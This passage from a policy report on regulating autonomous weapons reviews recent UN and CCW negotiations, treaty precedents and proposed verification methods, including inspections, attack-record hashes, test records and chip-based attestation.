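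| Maven, with a person approving each strike | No | No | No | No |

All four definitions cover drones that search for targets by themselves, the weapons that worry most people in the debate. The definitions differ mainly on older and defensive weapons. The narrow definition could make agreement easier, since no army would have to justify missiles it has owned for decades. But an inspector would have to examine a missile's software to classify it, because a missile that recognises radars from stored descriptions looks just like one that learned to recognise them from examples.

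A definition can also be so narrow that it covers almost nothing. In 2018 a Chinese position paper listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it keeps learning by itself beyond what people expect. Even the drone in Zaporizhzhia would probably not meet the learning condition.

None of the definitions in the table covers terminal guidance or Maven, so a treaty based on any of them would leave out most of the machine learning that armed forces used in Ukraine and Iran. Such a treaty would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, where people approved the target, but the duty of precaution did apply.

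### The votes in New York

While the experts met in Geneva, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, votes on a text before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | What the text sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
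| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same report |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The first row comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and the next two from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The vote counts hardly changed over three years, but the request that states approved became much stronger. In 2023, India voted against the text, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. In October 2026, the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and the nine abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

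The vote total for that resolution overstates governments' commitment, because voting for it does not oblige them to do anything. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 states that backed a treaty at the November conference. That is a considerable increase in under three months, though both counts come from organisations that want a treaty.

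### The November conference

The parties to the CCW began a review conference, normally held every five years, on 16 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Early on 21 November, after overrunning, the conference instead gave the experts two more years.

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group will develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form in 2028. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the CCW. In October, the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year. The length of the mandate falls between these two positions, and the legal form remains undecided.

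Reports describe the result differently. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) calls it the opening of formal negotiations, whereas Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls it an extension of discussions. The result seems to fall in between. The experts' old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and their new one is to elaborate the instrument itself, which is a real step. But they must agree on its legal form by consensus, and the states that refused a binding mandate can refuse again in 2028.

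Reports also differ on which countries obstructed the talks. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel, and describes their opposition to a binding instrument as the main obstacle. Texas Public Radio reports that Russia and the United States were accused of obstruction, and attributes most of it to Russia. In September, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) cited a campaign group that also counted India among the key opponents.

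At the September meetings, the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He insisted that the talks stay within the CCW. The American delegate didn't reject an instrument, and asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The United States specified only in October that the result should be non-binding. India wanted enough time for deliberation and no stigma attached to new technology. Türkiye was the most direct, saying that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The clearest public evidence of Israel's position is its vote against the October resolution.

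China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which she considers calculated ambiguity. Because other states refused first, China has not had to decide whether to accept one.

The conference also failed to formally review the convention because of procedural disputes. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was trying to use the rules of procedure to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference. If that was the cause, talks on autonomous weapons depend partly on unrelated disputes.

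### A treaty or existing law

The Austrian delegate argued in September that states need legal clarity, because differing national interpretations would undermine the law. The disagreement over the word "must" supports his argument. A treaty could also add rules that existing law lacks. Current law allows a weapon to target soldiers by itself if it can distinguish them from civilians, and the ICRC wants to prohibit that without waiting to see how well the software works. Clear prohibitions are easier to teach and apply than case-by-case judgements about error rates.

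Opponents answer that the rules such weapons would break are already in force. For example, it is already unlawful to use a drone on a road where it can't tell lorries from school buses. New rules for a changing technology might also prohibit something useful, such as software that attacks a tank more accurately than a frightened pilot would. The American proposal for states to share their national practices could spread good testing methods sooner than a treaty could. Some states that resist new prohibitions are willing to write down the existing ones. In 2025 Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea were among those that submitted draft articles based on current law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

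The case for relying on existing law depends on states applying it strictly to themselves, and recent wars give little reason to expect that. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams before the war with Iran. According to several analysts, Russia tolerates a high error rate in drones that pick their own targets. A treaty would not solve this by itself, because the states whose conduct causes the most concern are among those that refuse to join one. It would mainly influence states that want to follow the law and want to know exactly what it requires, and manufacturers that want to sell to them.

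A treaty can be combined with guidance on good practice. Switzerland's delegate said his country still wants a binding instrument but is open to combining binding and political commitments. For instance, states could agree to a binding ban on unpredictable weapons and leave testing methods to a document that experts can update. France was willing to accept a mandate for negotiations but was ready to settle for less. If the 2028 recommendation goes beyond a non-binding text, a mixture of this kind seems the most likely result.

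### Leaving Geneva

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate it without the states that object. States have done this for two other kinds of weapons. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban them, and Canada invited willing states to conclude a ban within about a year. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban in Ottawa. In 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Norway then started separate talks, and states signed a ban two years later.

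After the 2021 CCW conference, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, compared the deadlock with the conditions that had produced those two treaties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants a binding treaty within a year, in whatever forum works, and names the General Assembly as one possibility. Judging by the October vote, such a treaty could attract a large majority of states.

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions are less encouraging precedents for what happens after a ban is adopted. Most of the world's states joined the landmine treaty, and its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both treaties. Russia and Ukraine have used mines and cluster munitions on a large scale since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland,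 Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The bans changed many armies' stockpiles but failed where governments feared a war for survival, which is also where autonomous weapons are developing fastest.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than landmines. Many generals in the 1990s thought they could do without mines, whereas several governments now expect autonomy to decide battles. Compliance is harder to check because autonomy can be added by a software update, while a mine is a recognisable object.

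States that want to keep the talks in Geneva stress who takes part there. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* favours the CCW because all the major military powers belong to it. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the discussion elsewhere, and South Korea fears that competing sets of rules would weaken one another. Russia makes a similar argument, though it also benefits from a forum where it can block any result.

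Panama's delegate mentioned a middle course, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September are already a majority of the 128. But the article also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations in Geneva without being able to secure a treaty.

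## Verifying limits on military software

Any treaty on autonomous weapons would leave each member wondering whether the others were complying. Verification, the process of checking compliance, has worked best for things inspectors can count and measure, even when a forbidden weapon looked much like a permitted one.

### How inspectors told two missiles apart

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By May 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

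The difficult case was a pair of Soviet missiles that travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight.

| | SS-20 | SS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5,000 km | 10,500 km |
| Warheads | 3 | 1 |
| Stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 m | 3.07 m |
| Under the treaty | Banned | Allowed |

The first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike but were not identical, as some accounts claim. The treaty allowed a new missile to have one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. American negotiators still worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

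Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors kept watch day and night at the gates of the Votkinsk factory, which assembled the SS-25 missile. They could not enter the plant, but they could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and look inside.

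At missile bases, the inspectors counted warheads without seeing them by measuring the neutrons that warheads emit, which pass through the wall of a canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took benchmark readings in 1989 at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. At later inspections, a reading within 50% of the benchmark cleared the missile. If the difference was larger, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, regardless of the readings.

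Three warheads should emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one similar warhead, so a 50% tolerance allowed for measurement errors without letting an SS-20 through. The reading also revealed little about how the warhead worked, which made it acceptable to the country under inspection.

Physical checks still led to disputes. In December 1993 Russia moved what it called a training model of a new missile out of Votkinsk and refused to let the Americans use all their inspection methods on it, according to a US compliance report quoted in *From the Archive* (2026). In 2019 Russia displayed the canister of a cruise missile that the United States considered a violation, and said the missile had a range of 480 km. American officials stayed away, since looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly. The United States left the treaty that August. Russia then observed a voluntary moratorium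 on deploying such missiles until August 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

### What changes when the limit is on code

Two drones can have the same airframe, camera, chip and warhead and differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval before attacking. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that turning one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons.

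Inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron reading for code. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computations. Reading the files would help only partly, because a trained detector consists of millions of numbers, and inspectors can't tell from them what the weapon will attack.

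A military can also change its software after inspectors leave. If loading a new version takes five minutes per drone, 50 soldiers could update 10,000 drones in about 17 hours. Hiding or rebuilding 10,000 missiles would take years.

Inspection would also expose secrets. An inspector with a copy of a detector could learn which vehicles it misses and help their own army camouflage its lorries accordingly. An article in War on the Rocks argues that, with AI, each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information, while efforts to limit the exposure leave doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more assurance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can check AI systems without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Such tools are more developed for data centres than for drones.

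### What random inspections can find

Inspectors don't need to examine every weapon. Suppose that a share s of a large force carries forbidden software, that inspectors choose n weapons at random, and that each inspection has a chance r of recognising the software when it is there. The chance of finding at least one violation is:

P = 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

If 5% of the weapons in a force carry the software and inspections never miss it, inspectors who examine 60 weapons chosen at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one that carries it. The size of the force hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

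| Share with forbidden software | Chance that 60 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If 1 per cent of the drones Ukraine produced each month in 2025 had broken a treaty's limits, that would have been more than 2,000 drones, and 60 random inspections a month would have missed all of them more often than not. Inspecting 299 a month would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and would be affordable under any serious treaty.

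Reading the code that the drone will actually use is therefore a bigger obstacle than carrying out enough inspections. The 95% figure holds only if inspectors read that code every time. If they recognise the forbidden software only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 78%, and if they recognise it one time in ten, to 26%. If the army loads the software the night before an attack, earlier inspections would find nothing, however many there were.

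Inspectors can also sample only the weapons they know about, and a drone workshop is much easier to hide than a uranium plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that early nuclear safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although all the hidden programmes either came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

Finding one violation would also be weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than it was under the missile treaty. A crew would not load an SS-20 missile into an SS-25 canister by accident, but a unit could plausibly install the wrong version of a program. Inspectors would have to find several cases before they could tell a policy from a mistake.

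### Limits on size, range and numbers

When limits on software are hard to verify, states can limit something visible instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth give the example that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles by range, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

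Under a physical limit, a state would have to prove that it does not have a certain kind of machine, or has no more than an agreed number. Inspectors could check bomb bays and the attachment points for weapons under an aircraft's wings. But states would lose the permitted uses of these machines along with the forbidden ones. To rule out autonomous drones, Ukraine would have to give up the remotely flown drones its defence depends on.

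Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund University, would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles but thinks it is too late for one. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he counts around 40 countries that already have armed uncrewed aircraft. Small drones are the hardest to limit because soldiers can easily arm civilian models. Numerical limits are more realistic for uncrewed combat jets, warships and large long-range drones, which need airfields, ports or factories that satellites can watch.

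The radio receiver or cable that carries a person's approval to a drone is one physical feature that does bear on autonomy. A rule could require a working link on every drone able to search for targets, and inspectors could check for it. Finding a link would prove little, because the software could ignore it and an army could remove the receiver in wartime. But wreckage without a link would be evidence of a violation.

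### Records of who ordered each attack

Gubrud and Altmann think it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They propose checking after an attack whether a person ordered it. Altmann's 2024 article updates the scheme, which has four steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record.
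2. A sealed device on the console, which they call a glass box because its design is public, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the original, and nobody can reconstruct the original from it. The box stores the hash with the time.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The time on the console has to be earlier.
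4. An international organisation collects the codes. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, it asks for the full records of some attacks, at random or after a complaint, and checks that they still produce the same hashes.

Hash codes of attack records would prove that a record has not changed since the attack and that a command came before the shot, without revealing anything about attacks that the organisation never asks about. A common type of hash takes only 32 bytes, so two hashes for each of 100,000 attacks would fill 6.4 megabytes, about the size of one or two photographs.

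Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. That is plausible for a large reusable aircraft, but a sealed, inspected device would be a noticeable expense on a $500 FPV drone that destroys itself. For such weapons, he suggests that the drone send its data to the console before impact and that the console store both hashes. This is cheaper, but the weapon no longer holds independent evidence, and Altmann says the rules for this case still need to be worked out.

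The scheme is weakest in the situations where machine learning has helped weapons most. If jamming cuts the link after a pilot has marked a target, the log would show which vehicle the pilot marked but not whether the drone hit that vehicle or another one. For the strike in Zaporizhzhia, a Russian log might accurately have shown an officer entering the petrol station's coordinates, but it would not have revealed that the software apparently chose the exact target, which investigators needed the wreckage to find out.

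A hash also cannot show that a record was true when the army made it. Software could issue the "human" command, and Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a particular person acted. The log would show how long the operator took to decide, but not whether they thought about the decision. Outsiders could then see from the data if an operator spent twenty seconds on each target, which they cannot check now.

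The random checks have the same limitation as random inspections of drones. An army could leave an attack out of the system, so the organisation would have to draw some of its sample from satellite images, witnesses and wreckage. Altmann suggests two other warning signs, a weapon that reacts too fast for a person to have decided and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

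### Test records

An army would be reckless to rely on an autonomous weapon it had never tested. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials under full autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide such trials on a large scale. They therefore propose combining the logs with routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store these weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, who may know about tests missing from the records.

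Test records could also support a rule that sets a standard instead of a ban. A treaty could, for example, allow a weapon only if it attacked fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it encountered. If the weapon encountered 300 civilian vehicles in a trial and attacked none, inspectors could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1% in those conditions. Verifying a limit of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 vehicles. Ukraine's September trial of guidance modules was far too small to verify limits like these.

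Sharing records would be very risky for the host, because records detailed enough to be useful also show an enemy where the weapon fails. Inspectors could reduce this risk by bringing their own test pictures, running them on the host's computer and taking away only the scores.

Even honestly kept test records would leave gaps. To an outside observer, a test of a drone that selects its own target would look almost the same as a test of terminal guidance. A country at war can also test weapons in attacks on its enemy, as Russia appears to do over Kyiv.

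Software can also be written to detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that cut emissions when it detected laboratory conditions. Independent researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The military equivalent would be to compare weapons' test records with what they hit in combat.

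### Proof from the drone's own chip

A more ambitious idea is to have the drone's computer prove which software it is running. A small security processor computes a hash of the software as the computer starts, signs it with a secret key that never leaves the processor, and sends the signed hash to the inspectors. They compare it with the hash of a version both sides have approved. The inspectors would need to examine the approved version only once, and every later check would take seconds.

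In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how international agreements might use a processor that sits beside an AI chip, in a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip has done, and a stricter version could block software that breaks agreed rules. They suggest that states could use it to show that their drones require a person's involvement, but call the idea quite speculative.

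Rival governments would first have to trust the processor. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and a hidden weakness in hardware used to verify a treaty would be worse. Aarne and Petrie propose that the rivals design the processor together, or that each side supply its own and the device lock itself when the two processors disagree. A second processor might raise the overhead from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

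Inspectors would also test one finished device in a thousand in great detail. At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. They would have only a 1% chance of catching a batch of ten, though even ten could matter in long-range weapons.

For drones, the bigger difficulty lies outside the processor, because a proof that a chip runs approved software does not show that the chip steers the drone. Aarne and Petrie ask how to prevent an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins, and how rivals could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon. They also doubt that a chip could detect whether it was flying a drone, much less whether the drone carried packages or bombs. Their system focuses on the most powerful chips and would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which are about as fast as the computers in many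 drones.

Frequent retraining complicates verification as much as it does legal reviews. A compromise would be to lock only the part of the software that waits for a person's command and let the detector change. Scharre and Lamberth mention storing code that must not change in read-only memory, or building it into the chip. They also warn that continuous monitoring could raise a false alarm, for example if a routine update just before a conflict looked like preparation to break the treaty.

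Most research on such proofs concerns data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising ways to check what leading AI developers do, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* expects the hardware to take several years to develop and deploy. Companies have commercial reasons to build some of it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that they will make it as secure as states demand in arms control.

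### Notifications and incident channels

Confidence-building measures reduce mistrust and the risk of accidental escalation by sharing information, without necessarily limiting any weapon. *AI and International Security*, a report by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, provides a basis for such measures by sorting the dangers of AI into groups, including miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

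Under the INF Treaty, each side updated its list of missiles and their locations every six months and gave ten days' notice before launching missiles to destroy them. States could similarly announce large exercises with autonomous weapons, exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed systems, or agree on how armed uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for crewed warships in 1972, after a series of dangerous encounters at sea.

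An incident channel would let a government quickly explain that an attack was a malfunction. Others may not believe this if nobody can say why the software failed, a danger that Fujimoto and Benz take from an expert discussion of nuclear command. Altmann's hashes could help even without a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes, and a government accused of a deliberate attack could release the full record for the intermediary to check against them and confirm that it was genuine.

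These measures are cheap, but they prove very little, because a state can give false information or not answer the telephone. Information can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway notified Russia before the 1995 launch of a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the radar crews, and Russia mistook the rocket for a missile.

### When arms control has worked

Scharre and Lamberth studied arms control attempts from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply in practice and see whether others do, and how many states have to agree. The table applies these conditions to three cases.

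| Condition | INF missiles | Blinding lasers | Drones that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High | Low | High and probably rising |
| Clear line | Range | Intended to blind permanently | Disputed, and hidden in software |
| Ability to comply | Good | Good | Poor under heavy jamming |
| Ability to check | On-site inspections | Victims' injuries | Weak |
| States needed | Two | Most armed forces | Dozens |

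Limits on weapons can fail if they are too hard to comply with in wartime, a risk that is easy to overlook. Before both world wars, states tried to restrict how submarines attacked merchant ships, but the rules made submarines much less effective, and restraint collapsed during the wars. A rule that a person must approve each target could fail in the same way if jamming regularly cut the link between the weapon and its operator.

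Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually hold better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They also find that an agreement's legal status has made little difference to its success, and that fear of the enemy responding in kind has mattered more. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it.

Their history cannot fully separate the effect of agreements from that of a lack of interest in the weapons, because many of the successes, as they acknowledge, involved weapons of limited use. Few generals wanted blinding lasers, for example. Restraint over effective weapons, such as gas, is rarer but more relevant to drones.

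They conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. In a later journal article, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call AI arms control "difficult but not impossible". Judged by the table, autonomous drones at the front are among the least promising candidates for limits. Human control over nuclear launch has better prospects, because few states have to agree and leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision for themselves. But such control is almost impossible to observe from outside, so an agreement would have to rest mainly on those reasons.

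### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argued in 2026 that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research. Treaties have relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. No comparable measurement exists for a trained model, and research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that experts generally accept.

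They want states and researchers to agree on which parts of a military system inspectors may see, such as its parameters, code, training data and logs, and to develop tests that several countries would trust to detect dangerous abilities. Because it may be too early for negotiations, they also recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

Fujimoto and Benz take the objections to arms control seriously. Openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and some scholars think that arms control can make war more likely by disturbing a balance of power. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The closest precedent for limiting military AI may be the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification despite decades of negotiation. Like AI, biology has many private participants, widely available research tools and mostly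 civilian uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect limits on AI to be even harder to verify.

Their case is strongest for large models that advise commanders. Nobody knows how to establish in advance that such a model will not recommend escalation, and AI researchers are the most likely to find out. For drones, the remaining work has less to do with AI. The hash functions in Altmann's scheme are standard software, and protecting a chip against tampering is a problem for hardware engineers. Altmann considers political will the main problem, which researchers can influence only indirectly.

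### Rules on use without full verification

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, which reports on Fujimoto and Benz's paper, concludes that verification has to work before any agreement can depend on it. Past agreements only partly support this. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which states regularly respect without compliance measures. Scharre and Lamberth add the 1925 ban on using gas. The American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s on strategic missiles relied on each side's own satellites to verify compliance.

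Arms agreements have also failed. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. A formal power to inspect doesn't guarantee inspections either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no state has ever requested one.

A rule needs more verification when a country could gain more by cheating. A government that secretly kept a few nuclear weapons after everyone else had disarmed could threaten any rival. A government that secretly put autonomous software on 1% of its drones would gain little until it used the software widely, and its opponent could then do the same within days. Fast software updates make inspection nearly useless, but they also allow quick retaliation, which is a reason to prefer rules on use to rules on possession, at least between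 opponents of similar strength. An armed group or a much weaker country may not be able to respond the same way.

Rules on use can be enforced only if someone notices violations. Gas leaves recognisable injuries, but autonomous and piloted drones cause the same wounds. Rules about what an autonomous weapon may hit are easier to check than rules about how it chose its target. If states accepted the Red Cross proposal that such weapons attack only objects like tanks and warships, a strike on a group of people by a drone that had searched for them and had no receiver for a pilot's commands would be strong evidence of a violation, regardless of its operators' records.

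The landmine treaty relies heavily on outside evidence of this kind. Campaign groups run the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as in effect the treaty's verification mechanism. A similar monitor for autonomous weapons could start work before any treaty exists. It would need access to wreckage, which usually ends up with the army that came under attack.
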